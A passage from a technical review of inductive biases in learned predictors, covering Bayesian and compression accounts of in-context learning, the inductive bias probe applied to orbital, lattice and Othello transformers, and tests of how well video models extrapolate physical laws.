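The preference was clearest in short prompts, where order-1 and order-3 statistics differ most. A transformer trained on orders 1 and 3 stayed close to order-1 statistics on order-1 prompts of every length tested. It was also tested on two orders it had never seen. On order-4 prompts it used order-3 statistics, and on order-2 prompts its outputs were about as close to order-2 as to order-3 statistics. Whether this departs from the Bayesian prediction is hard to say, because Deora and colleagues compared the outputs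 with simple counts and not with the exact mixture. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) explains that the exact predictor also smooths its counts by adding a fixed number, determined by the training prior, to each one.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, computed exact Bayesian predictions and compared their loss in bits with that of transformers. In their simplest test, they trained one transformer on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with any bias. On coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, identifying which of the two biases a coin has adds 1 bit to the loss, while learning an unknown bias over 256 flips adds about 3.3 bits. The first transformer's loss should therefore be about 2.3 bits lower. On the test sequences, the exact Bayesian difference was 2.290 bits, and the transformers' difference was 2.293.

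The researchers also tested a transformer outside its training family. Each of 64 labels stood for a pair of symbols, and the two symbols in a pair followed separate order-1 chains. The assignment of labels to pairs stayed fixed during training, but the researchers shuffled it for the test. For one group of sources, they calculated that a Bayesian predictor with the training prior would lose 2.237 bits per token more than a predictor that knew the source, however long the sequence became. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's excess loss was 2.309 bits per token.

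This is strong evidence against a general preference for short descriptions. Stating how the labels were shuffled takes about 296 bits, and a learner that could do this would make up those bits through better predictions within about 130 tokens. Finding the right shuffle may need more computation than a transformer has, but transformers can solve a smaller version of the problem if training includes it. When every training sequence had its own random table for 16 labels, eight-layer transformers were within 0.003 bits per token of the exact Bayesian predictor after 1,024 tokens.

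### Next-token training as compression

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, propose instead that the training objective itself favours simple models. A transformer learns by predicting each item in a sequence from the items before it. The sum of its log-losses is exactly the length of a prequential code, the same kind of code later used to measure the complexity of shortcut features. Here the learner is the transformer with its weights fixed, and the "training set" is the prompt so far. Rules that can be learned from few examples have short codes, so Elmoznino and colleagues argue that minimising next-token loss over many tasks jointly minimises the error and complexity of the models the transformer infers from its prompts.

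To test this, they trained two transformers that were identical except for the question at the end of each prompt. One had to predict the label of a new input, as in ordinary next-token training, and the other had to reproduce the label of an input already in the prompt. They made both transformers compress the prompt into a short vector so that the second one couldn't look up the answer. The transformer trained on new inputs generalised better from short prompts, and its advantage was larger on harder tasks. With long prompts the two did equally well. When they had the transformers fit polynomials to 15 noisy points, the one trained on old inputs used unnecessary high-order terms.

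The compression account and the Bayesian account have much more in common than their vocabulary suggests. By the chain rule of probability, the marginal likelihood is itself a prequential code length:

$$-\log_2 p(X \mid s) = \sum_{t} -\log_2 p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t, s).$$

The penalty on free parameters is the total extra loss from having to learn them. After t flips of a coin, imperfect knowledge of its bias adds about 0.72/t bits to the expected loss on the next flip, which sums over T flips to half of log₂ T plus a constant. The Bayesian mixture also has the shortest expected prequential code of any predictor on the training distribution. Comparing prediction of new labels with prediction of old ones therefore can't decide between the accounts, because training on new labels should work better under both.

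The Bayesian and compression accounts have different implications when training scores only some of the predictions. The best prediction at a given position is the same whether or not the loss includes earlier positions, so on the Bayesian account, leaving the first half of each sequence out of the loss should not affect predictions in the second half. Elmoznino and colleagues conjectured that this omission would weaken the pressure towards compression and harm generalisation. In their experiment, it worsened predictions early in the sequence, where the transformer had received no training, but there was no statistically significant difference after 100 tokens, the halfway point. They acknowledge that full training didn't seem to produce simpler models in this setting. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* scores only the last token of each sequence, and the optimal predictor is still the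 Bayesian one.

Elmoznino and colleagues have a better argument against the Bayesian account in cases where a transformer departs from its training distribution. They cite a 2023 finding by Allan Raventós and colleagues that transformers trained on a large but finite set of regression tasks behave as if their prior were much broader than that set, which lets them solve new tasks. One can always describe this as Bayesian inference with some other prior, but Elmoznino and colleagues object that such an explanation could fit any result. They suggest instead that the transformers lacked the capacity to encode all the training tasks and learned a simpler approximation. That seems plausible, but it concerns the complexity of the learner, whereas next-token loss measures only how well the learner compresses its prompts.

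A more direct test would use short prompts, where the exact odds between two classes are only a few bits, and check whether transformers consistently favour the simpler class more than those odds justify. Feder and Urbanke came close to this by mixing three families of sources without revealing which one produced each sequence. After four tokens, their four-layer transformers were on average 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits from the exact Bayesian predictor in two runs, which leaves little room for an additional simplicity bias, at least for these families.

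### Tests on language models

The training distribution of a commercial language model is too complicated to calculate exact odds, so researchers can only observe which rule the model follows. Deora and colleagues tested GPT-4 on strings of five to seven bits. The simple rule copied the first bit, and the complex rule took the majority of three bits. When both rules fitted every example in the prompt, GPT-4 mostly followed the simple rule on new strings where the two disagreed. When the examples contradicted the simple rule, its answers agreed more with the majority rule.

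The second half of this test has a flaw. As Deora and colleagues describe the contradicting prompts, the majority rule and the first bit disagree on every example, so every label, including the correct final answer, is the opposite of the first bit. GPT-4 could have answered correctly by negating the first bit, without considering the majority. The first half also doesn't show why GPT-4 preferred the simple rule, since the first position in a string may stand out for other reasons. Copying a randomly chosen bit would have been a better test. Each setting had only 50 prompts. The result also isn't a direct analogue of the Markov-chain experiment, because neither rule contains the other as a special case.

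Other studies of language models suggest that simple rules have an advantage. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) gave several models examples of invented numerical concepts, such as "bnik". The models learned a concept more easily if it had a short definition in a small logical language chosen by the researchers. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-3 was biased towards increasing functions, although examples in the prompt could shift this bias. But Elmoznino and colleagues found that GPT-4 couldn't learn a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind from examples. It did worse than a small transformer trained on the game, and even worse than a baseline that ignored the guess and predicted labels by their frequency in the prompt. Apparently, a task having a short rule isn't enough for a model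 to learn it from examples if the model can't work out the rule's consequences.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the GPT-4 test on a model from 2025 or 2026. In the closest study, *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) used a different task. They asked seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4, to write hypotheses that explain a set of facts about invented categories arranged in a tree. To use familiar names, if the observations imply that rats and squirrels are mammals, a model could state this separately for each or cover both with "all rodents are mammals". Sun and Saparov scored an answer by how many observations each hypothesis helped to explain on average, relative to the simplest solution. In their example, an answer that uses five hypotheses where three would do scores 0.67.

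The models generally found the simplest hypothesis more than 80% of the time with the shallowest trees and a single missing fact. Accuracy fell with deeper trees and several missing facts, and the models often gave hypotheses that explained every observation but were not the simplest. Worked examples in the prompt and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers helped only moderately. These results are consistent with the Markov-chain experiments, because a transformer can give the simpler class more weight in its predictions without being able to search for the simplest explanation and write it down.

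## Transformers trained on planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a law of gravitational force. For a single planet around a much heavier star, both accounts give the same positions, but Newton's also gives other quantities, such as how hard the star pulls on the planet. A transformer that predicts orbits accurately could be relying on either account, or on neither.

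In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained on planetary orbits has a bias towards Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times lower than a baseline that repeats the last position, and still about 1,000 times lower when predicting 100 steps ahead. But when they fine-tuned it on new physical tasks, it did not generalise in line with Newtonian mechanics.

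Both accounts fit the training data equally well, because the simulation left out the gravity between planets and so made every orbit an exact ellipse. The choice between them therefore depends on the learner's bias, as it does with the two rules for continuing 1, 2, 4.

### The inductive bias probe

Next-step accuracy can't reveal this bias, because both accounts predict the next step. Vafa and colleagues instead looked at how the model extrapolates from a few labels on new tasks. If its bias follows a proposed state, its predictions should depend on that state whatever quantity it is learning. For orbits, the proposed state consists of the masses of the planet and star, their relative position and their relative velocity. The test, which they call an inductive bias probe, works as follows:

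1. Pick a random function of the state (for orbits, a weighted sum of its components) and use it to label 100 examples.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model on these labels and record its predictions on a fixed set of new inputs.
3. Repeat this for 100 functions, starting from the original pretrained model each time.
4. For each pair of new inputs, measure how close the predictions are, on average across the 100 fine-tuned copies.
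5. Do the same for an oracle, which is a simple model that learns from the same kind of labels but receives the true state as its input.

A hundred labels don't determine a function, so there is often no single right answer for a new input. The probe therefore doesn't score accuracy. It checks whether inputs with similar states get similar predictions across the whole collection of tasks. With squared error, the closeness of two inputs x and x′ is

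$$\hat I(x,x') = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\!\left[\big(\hat m_D(x)-\hat m_D(x')\big)^2\right],$$

where $\hat m_D$ is the model after fine-tuning on dataset D. The oracle has its own closeness for each pair. The researchers group the pairs by the oracle's value and plot the model's average closeness in each group. The result reads like a calibration curve, and a model that extrapolates as the oracle does gives points on the 45-degree line. The orbital transformer's points were far from this line. It often gave similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state.

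When the states are discrete and the labels are 0 or 1, the probe reduces to two scores:

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \text{same state}\big],$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \text{different states}\big].$$

R-IB measures whether the model respects state, meaning that it treats inputs with the same state alike. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes different states. A model that always answers 0 does perfectly on R-IB and fails on D-IB, while random guessing does the reverse. Each state gets a random label, so even a perfect learner gives two different states the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores to account for this, so 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

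### Force predictions and symbolic regression

Force is a simple function of Newtonian state, so a model with the right bias should learn it from few examples. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 1% of the true force vectors for the eight planets of our solar system. They scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit had length one, which left only the direction and the inverse-square dependence on distance to learn. The transformer predicted the forces poorly, while an oracle that averaged the labels of the two training examples with the nearest true states did well.

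They then fine-tuned the transformer on force magnitudes from a larger set of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that matches a set of predictions. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples they tried, but it produced five different formulas from the transformer's predictions, all wrong. Three of the five don't include distance. One of these is F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. This expression always lies between 0.54 and 1, whereas the inverse-square force changes by a factor of almost 20,000 over the range of orbit sizes in training.

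The symbolic regression result shows that the transformer's predictions don't follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also write that the model behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample, which goes further than the evidence. According to their appendix, the five samples are random sets of predictions from one fine-tuned model. If those predictions follow no short formula, symbolic regression will probably return a different bad fit each time, even if the model doesn't switch between laws.

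Using force magnitudes is also a problem because the force is proportional to the planet's own mass. A light planet's orbit around a heavy star doesn't depend on that mass, so the transformer can't infer it from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Their experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass addresses the problem better, because both bodies move and their masses can be inferred from the motion. The probe's results were still poor, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

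The researchers also tried a small version of the force task on three language models: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given a planet's positions at 450 times and the force magnitude at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining magnitudes. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most predictions were poor, and symbolic regression again failed to find Newton's law. All three models date from 2025 and have been replaced by newer ones, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

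### Lattices and Othello

The probe gives clearer numbers in two settings with discrete states. In the lattice task, an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions, and the model sees only the moves. In the board game Othello, the model sees which square each player chose, and the state is the resulting board. The same moves played in a different order can lead to the same board or a different one. The Othello test used only reorderings of the same ten moves, so a model couldn't score well just by checking which squares the players had used.

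The researchers compared transformers with four kinds of network that carry a running state forward: recurrent networks (RNNs), LSTMs, and two versions of Mamba, a newer design. Each cell below gives the score without pretraining, then with it.

| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
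| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

After pretraining, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move every time in the lattice and 99.9% of the time in Othello. In the lattice, however, it scored lowest of the five pretrained networks. In Othello, pretraining left its R-IB almost unchanged and lowered its D-IB.

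However, pretraining helped the transformer learn new facts about the board. Its accuracy at judging which player had more tiles rose from 75.4% to 95.6%. The probe therefore did not detect something useful the transformer had learned.

Vafa and colleagues argue that the probe's scores predict this kind of transfer. They combine the scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 with accuracy on three new tasks, but they omit the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with higher combined scores tended to do worse. One untrained RNN strongly influences these correlations, because its nearly random predictions give it a D-IB of 0.99, which makes its combined score very large. R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy, at roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

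Vafa and colleagues also asked what the networks use in place of the full state. One possibility is that they group together states that allow the same next moves. In the lattice, for example, they might group the three middle positions, where all three moves are legal. If so, networks should confuse two states more often when those states have the same legal moves, and all five did. For the Othello transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to write out the board, the boards were often wrong but still implied the right set of legal moves.

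This grouping only partly fits the training objective. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different moves a turn later, so a network that plays legally through a whole game needs more information than the current list of legal moves. The grouping seems to describe the distinctions the networks carry over most readily to new tasks, not everything they track.

### What the probe assumes

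The orbital result depends on which functions of the state count as simple. The oracle received positions and velocities, and the labels were weighted sums of them. A model could instead represent an orbit by its ellipse, its period and the planet's current position on the ellipse. These quantities determine the velocity and the star's mass, but velocity is a complicated function of them, so the model might well extrapolate differently from the oracle. A poor score therefore shows that the model isn't biased towards simple functions of the proposed state, but the model may still encode that state or have a compact world model of its own.

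The scores also depend on the fine-tuning. With ten examples per task, the Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36. With 500 examples, it had an R-IB of 0.58 and a D-IB of 0.85. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that turns a dataset into predictions, so including the fine-tuning is consistent with their aim. But they measure the bias of the pretrained weights and the fine-tuning method together, so adapting the same weights differently could give a different result.

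### How training choices change the solution

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, describe the orbital result as the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They conclude that training must encourage explanatory structure, because analysing a model afterwards can't extract structure it never learned. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tested which changes to training would be enough for a transformer to learn such structure. They changed how it represents positions, added noise to its inputs and shortened its memory.

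Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. Each token starts as a random vector, so neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn their order from data. In the released model, Liu and colleagues looked for the direction in the token vectors that best matched the true coordinate. This direction explained 86% of the variance (R² = 0.86), and points along a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters. They argue that a network that represents positions this poorly can't calculate distances reliably, and so can't calculate forces.

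They then studied how the map forms in a simpler task, predicting sine waves. The map's unexplained variance grew with the number of bins to the power 1.33 and fell with the amount of data to the power 1.15. Doubling the number of bins therefore required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. A poor linear map probably doesn't fully explain the failure on forces, though, because the released model predicted positions very accurately. It must have encoded precise spatial information in some form, perhaps one that a linear readout misses.

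The map is unnecessary if the coordinates are fed in as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the difference to accumulating errors. When a transformer generates an orbit, each prediction becomes part of its next input. Tokens restrict predictions to a fixed set of positions, but continuous predictions can drift without limit, and in many generated orbits the planet fell into the sun or flew away. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the input positions during training but kept the target positions clean, so the network learned to correct errors in its inputs. With a well-chosen amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than tokens at every dataset size they tested.

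The resulting transformer fitted ellipses. When its context held 100 positions, linear readouts recovered the lengths of the ellipse's axes and its orientation with an R² of about 0.998, but recovered force with an R² of only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues cut the context to two positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. Intermediate context lengths gave a steady transition between these results.

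A short calculation shows why the context matters so much. If r is the planet's position relative to the star, G the gravitational constant, M the star's mass and Δt a short time step, Newton's laws give approximately

$$r_{i+1} \approx 2r_i - r_{i-1} - GM\,\Delta t^2\,\frac{r_i}{\lVert r_i\rVert^3}.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the star's pull. With only two positions available, the network can't fit a curve to a long history, so it has to calculate the pull from the current position.

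When inputs are noisy and the context is long, fitting an ellipse predicts better than applying Newton's law. In these simulations GM is 1 and Δt is 0.2, so at a distance of 1 the pull shifts the next position by 0.04. The noise level that worked best had a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate, which gives the straight-line part of the formula an error of about 0.22, more than five times that shift. Fitting an ellipse to 100 noisy positions averages out much of the error. Liu and colleagues report that the transformers with long contexts made more accurate forecasts. Noise can therefore change which rule predicts best, as it did when Peters and colleagues flipped input bits. The transformers' use of an ellipse therefore isn't evidence of an inherent preference against Newton's law.

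### Whether the changes supply the answer

Liu and colleagues call their three changes minimal inductive biases. That description seems fair for continuous coordinates and noisy inputs, which are useful in many problems and contain nothing specific to gravity. By comparison, in 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from orbital data with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in.

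Limiting the context to two positions comes much closer to supplying the answer. Liu and colleagues chose two because they knew that Newton's equation is second order, so two successive positions determine the next one. This choice doesn't give away the inverse-square law, and many other mechanical systems are also second order, but it does restrict the network to the relevant information. Longer contexts gave more accurate forecasts, so someone who didn't know the answer would have had no obvious reason to choose two.

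Two positions are also enough only because every star in these simulations has the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varied from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's. The pull on a planet with the same two positions could therefore be ten times as strong in one system as in another. The network would need at least a third position to estimate the mass, so a context of two should fail on the original problem.

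The force readout is weaker evidence than its R² of 0.999 suggests. Rearranging the equation above gives the pull as r_{i+1} − 2r_i + r_{i−1}, divided by Δt². A network that predicts the next position accurately and retains the last two positions has all three terms, so a linear readout can recover the components of the force even if the network has no separate representation of force. The readout for the force's overall strength is better evidence, because strength isn't a linear combination of positions. Still, a readout shows only that the information is present. Changing the force representation and checking whether the forecast changes to match would show whether the network uses that information.

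Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would also generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. Related experiments give mixed support. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) found that longer contexts reduced errors on familiar systems, while errors on unfamiliar ones soon stopped falling. In *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026), transformers simulated the logistic map, a simple chaotic equation. The simulations had the right long-run period in 73.7% of cases with a context of four states and 24.5% with 255. But 255 states was far longer than the training sequences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a short context.

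### Physical readouts and long forecasts

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* that networks that represent forces better often don't forecast orbits better. They kept Vafa and colleagues' tokens and full context, and trained transformers of about the same size on 100,000 single-planet orbits. They then gave each network 32 positions of a new planet and had it generate the next 128 by itself.

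One group of networks predicted how the planet moved relative to its star. Some of these had a "pairwise" component, which computes a candidate for the next movement from the relative positions and motions of the bodies. Rotating the whole system rotates this candidate too. Others had an extra "temporal" loss, which trained the network so that its next internal state for a planet could be predicted from its current one and the planet's movement.

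To measure physical knowledge, the researchers trained a linear readout of acceleration while keeping the network fixed. An error of 1 is no better than always predicting zero. They also fine-tuned each network on 25 force labels per orbit and compared the predicted force directions with the true ones. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation on average.

| Network | Forecast error (AU²) | Acceleration readout error | Force direction after fine-tuning |
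|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | 0.203 | 0.987 | 0.37 |
| Relative, temporal loss | 0.140 | 0.994 | 0.54 |
| Pairwise | 0.063 | 0.988 | 0.25 |
| Pairwise, temporal loss | 0.144 | 0.994 | 0.29 |

Of the four networks, the pairwise network made the best forecasts but had the worst force directions. The network with the best force directions had more than twice the pairwise network's forecast error. None of the four had a useful linear readout of acceleration, although their forecast errors differed by a factor of three. The force directions come from a single pretraining run of each network, so their exact ranking may differ in other runs.

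Christou and colleagues provide firmer evidence from a comparison with five training runs. They trained ordinary next-token networks with and without the extra task of outputting the planet's angular momentum (a quantity that stays constant along an orbit). The extra task reduced the forecast error in all five runs. But it didn't improve force directions after fine-tuning, a measure that averaged 0.29 with and without the task, and the error in the full force vectors rose from 0.38 to 0.46.

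The average forecast error fell from 0.86 to 0.14 with the extra task, but mostly because one run without it had a very large error. The median fell only from 0.18 to 0.13. Training on a similar quantity that isn't conserved gave a lower error than training on angular momentum in two of the five runs, so it isn't clear that conservation was responsible for the improvement. Training networks to output forces didn't reliably help either. Over three runs, their average forecast error was 4.9, compared with 1.1 for ordinary networks, although errors varied enormously between runs for both kinds of network.

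Better forecasts didn't always obey physical laws more closely. When Christou and colleagues gave the networks the velocities and masses as inputs, the angular-momentum task reduced the average forecast error from 0.23 to 0.14 but increased the average drift in angular momentum, which should be zero, from 0.66 to 15.1. Next-token loss also didn't reliably predict forecast error. For the relative network, the researchers chose the strength of the temporal loss that gave the best next-token predictions on validation data, then trained four more networks with it. Those four had an average forecast error of 0.24, compared with 0.13 without the temporal loss.

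One reason for these mismatches is that a network can contain accurate physical information without using it to generate the next position. Christou and colleagues showed this in models that forecast a pendulum's motion from images. They added a component that learned the pendulum's equations of motion, but trained it so that it couldn't affect the models' ordinary forecasts, which had an average error of 0.88 radians over 20 seconds. When the new component generated the forecasts instead, the error fell to 0.22 radians.

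## Learned simulators outside their training range

The orbital transformers were mostly tested on new solar systems from the same simulator that produced their training data. A predictor can do well on such tests by applying a general law or by adapting the most similar examples from its training. The two methods give different predictions outside the training range. For a ball slower than any in training, a law that covers every speed still applies, while a predictor that adapts examples has only faster balls to work from.

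If every ball in a dataset keeps a constant speed and none moves slower than 2.5, the data fit a law of constant speed, but they also fit a law under which slower balls immediately speed up to 2.5. To rule out the second law, a model needs an inductive bias toward laws without exceptions, which is a simplicity bias under most measures.

### Simulated balls

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether video models have such a bias. They made two-dimensional videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling along a parabola. They trained diffusion models, which generate a video by gradually removing noise, on 30,000 to 3 million of these videos. Each model received three frames, enough to work out the velocities, and generated the rest.

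For constant motion within the training range, the best model's average velocity error was 0.012, barely above the 0.010 error from measuring velocity in the videos. Outside the range, the same model's error was 0.427. More training data didn't reliably reduce out-of-range error. A smaller model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

The models did much better on new combinations of familiar objects. In a second simulator, each video showed a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object falling and colliding, which allows 70 combinations. Kang and colleagues held out ten combinations and trained models on some or all of the others. Human judges found 67% of the models' videos of held-out combinations physically implausible when the models had trained on 6 combinations, 18% when they had trained on 30, and 10% when they had trained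 on all 60.

Further tests suggested that the models were copying training examples. When the training speeds were 1.0–1.25 and 3.75–4.0, and a ball started at a speed in between, its speed tended to drift toward one of the two ranges. When the gap between the ranges was narrower, the models mostly kept the right speed. In another test, the researchers used training speeds from 2.5 to 4.0 and added mirrored videos so that balls moved in both directions. A slower ball sometimes reversed direction after the third frame, although no ball in the training videos did. Kang and colleagues call this copying case-based generalisation, and suggest that the mirrored videos were the closest match to the slower ball.

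Speed alone can't explain that match. A ball moving right at 1.0 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. But a slow ball hardly moves in three frames, so its direction may be harder to tell, and a model trained only on fast balls must still predict a direction.

To find out which attributes decide the match, the researchers trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it red squares and blue balls. In all 1,400 tests, the object changed shape right after the given frames to fit its colour. Similar tests of the other pairs put colour first, followed by size, velocity and shape. This order may depend on the chosen values, since the speeds in some tests differed by a factor of four and the sizes only by a factor of two. As with shortcut features in classifiers, an attribute's prominence in the image could matter as much as its simplicity.

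Copying of this kind can be rational. A Bayesian predictor whose prior covered only speeds from 2.5 to 4.0 would treat a ball that seemed to move at 1.0 as a badly measured ball moving at 2.5. Kang and colleagues' results are therefore consistent with Bayesian prediction, but they are evidence against a simplicity bias strong enough to make the model predict constant motion at speeds outside the training range.

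### A lamp in an earthquake

Later evidence is more mixed. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video generators capture regularities that correlate with physics but don't enforce physical laws. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that physical plausibility can be decoded from the internal states of video diffusion models even when their videos break physical laws. As with the force readouts from orbital transformers, the models might not use this information.

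In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured which physical laws the motion in generated videos follows. They adapted six pretrained video models to show a lamp hanging from a ceiling that an earthquake shakes sideways. The models received the first frame and the ceiling's movement, and generated 12 seconds of video in two-second windows, each continuing from the last. The researchers trained small sets of added weights on 5,206 simulated videos, using only the usual video-generation loss. Before this training, none of the models produced a normal swing in 60 test cases.

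A pendulum at angle θ experiences a pull back toward the centre proportional to sin θ, which is approximately θ − θ³/6. For small swings the cubic term hardly matters, and the pendulum behaves like a linear spring. Li and colleagues tested the motion one order at a time:

- At first order, the lamp should swing most strongly when the shaking matches its natural frequency. All six models reproduced this resonance, with peaks within 6% of the correct strength.
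- At second order, the rigid rod should keep the lamp on a circular arc, so it rises at both ends of the swing. Five models did this. The sixth, SANA, departed too far from the arc.
- At third order, larger swings should take longer, because sin θ grows more slowly than θ. This effect is called softening.

If T₀ is the period of a very small swing, the period of a swing that reaches a maximum angle A (in radians) is

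$$T(A) = T_0\left(1 + \frac{A^2}{16} + \cdots\right).$$

A 60-degree swing of the lamp takes 7.1% longer than a 10-degree one. In the training windows, the nonlinear correction was only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement, and most of it came from the 1% of windows in which the lamp swung beyond 45 degrees. A strong bias toward either simple laws or frequent data would favour a constant period here.

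Five of the six models nevertheless reproduced the softening when they were first given two seconds of a true swing. Li and colleagues had the models continue the lamp's swing from 45 or 60 degrees with no further shaking. The models' median increase in period ranged from 60% to 132% of the correct increase. Because the models could have copied the longer period from the two-second clip, the researchers also tried a clip of a linear pendulum, whose period doesn't depend on amplitude. This lowered the percentages by only 2 to 20 points.

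Given a single frame instead of a clip, only the Wan model reproduced the softening, and only in three of four sampling runs. The Hunyuan model left the lamp motionless every time it started at 60 degrees, although its average position error in the main test was the second lowest, after Wan's. Li and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the pendulum law from the state it applies to. A model needs the lamp's velocity as well as its position to apply the law, and one frame doesn't show velocity.

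*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) reports that, in models that agents use for control, velocity was read out less accurately than position from the models' internal states. Velocity errors were mostly 3–22% of a shuffled baseline, compared with 0–7% for position, and prediction errors grew at high speeds. Some failures outside the training range may therefore come from inaccurate state estimates rather than from a failure to learn the physical law.

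The lamp experiment also tested extrapolation. Training used pendulum lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and the test included lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. Li and colleagues estimated the pendulum length that best fit each generated swing. At these two lengths, every estimate for three models fell outside the training range on the correct side, as did at least 33 of 36 for a fourth. The Wan model's median error was at most 6.3%, compared with 14–17% for copying the nearest training length.

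Pretraining seems to explain much of the difference from the results of Kang and colleagues, who trained their diffusion models from scratch. When Li and colleagues trained two models from scratch on the lamp videos, both had about half Wan's error on validation data and reproduced the softening after a two-second clip. But they extrapolated to new lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 fits, compared with all 36 for Wan. When given a scene with three hanging objects, the two models merged the objects into a single central one, which was the layout of every training video.

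This doesn't show whether the pretrained models extended a law. Their pretraining videos probably included hanging objects of many sizes, so a length of 0.70 metres was new to the lamp dataset but perhaps not to the models. The models may have combined a general law with what they learned from the lamp videos, or relied on a much larger set of similar examples from pretraining. A pendulum in a simulated world with an unfamiliar law of gravity would be a better test, because the models couldn't have learned the answer from their pretraining videos.

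The models had more trouble with brief events. In an extension of the experiment, Li and colleagues trained one version of Wan on lamps, double pendulums and a block that rocks on the floor. In the generated videos, the block lost only 31% of the rotation speed it should have lost at each impact. Li and colleagues suggest this is because softening affects every swing, while an impact lasts only a moment. If so, the share of the training data that shows a law's effect can matter more than how short the law is.

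### When a demonstration contradicts the usual rule

The lamp videos all followed the same law, but large swings were rare. Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026) varied the law in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*. Their benchmark, TailWorld, shows a disc colliding with a movable pillar. The bounciness of the collision and the ratio of the two masses differ between videos, but the objects look the same, so a model has to infer the rule from a demonstration.

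After the demonstration, the model sees half a second of a new scene before any collision and predicts the next five seconds. The researchers simulated two futures from the same starting state, one under the demonstrated rule and one under a rule common in training. A prediction closer to the second means the model followed the common rule despite the demonstration. Rare rules always made up 5% of the training samples, while common ones were 1, 4 or 16 times as frequent. This kept the expected number of rare examples fixed, so a worse result at 16 to 1 couldn't come from seeing fewer of them.

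After collisions, MaNGO, an existing model that adapts to demonstrations, made predictions closer to the future that common rules would produce than to the correct one. The main text shows this in plotted trajectories but doesn't report how often it happened, so the paper's title is stronger than this evidence justifies. Two pretrained video models, Cosmos and a smaller version of Wan, also predicted poorly, but Xiao and colleagues didn't fine-tune them for the task, so the models' errors may not reflect a preference for common rules.

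The researchers' own method, RIFT, makes the role of frequency explicit. It compares the demonstration with a collection of rules from training and chooses the rule e with the lowest value of

$$E_e - \tau \ln n_e.$$

Here E measures how badly the rule explains the demonstration (including any adjustment the rule needs), n is the number of times the rule occurred in training, and τ sets how much frequency counts. At τ = 1, a rule that is 16 times as common has an advantage of ln 16, about 2.8 (4 bits if E is read as a log-loss). At τ = 0, frequency has no direct effect on the choice.

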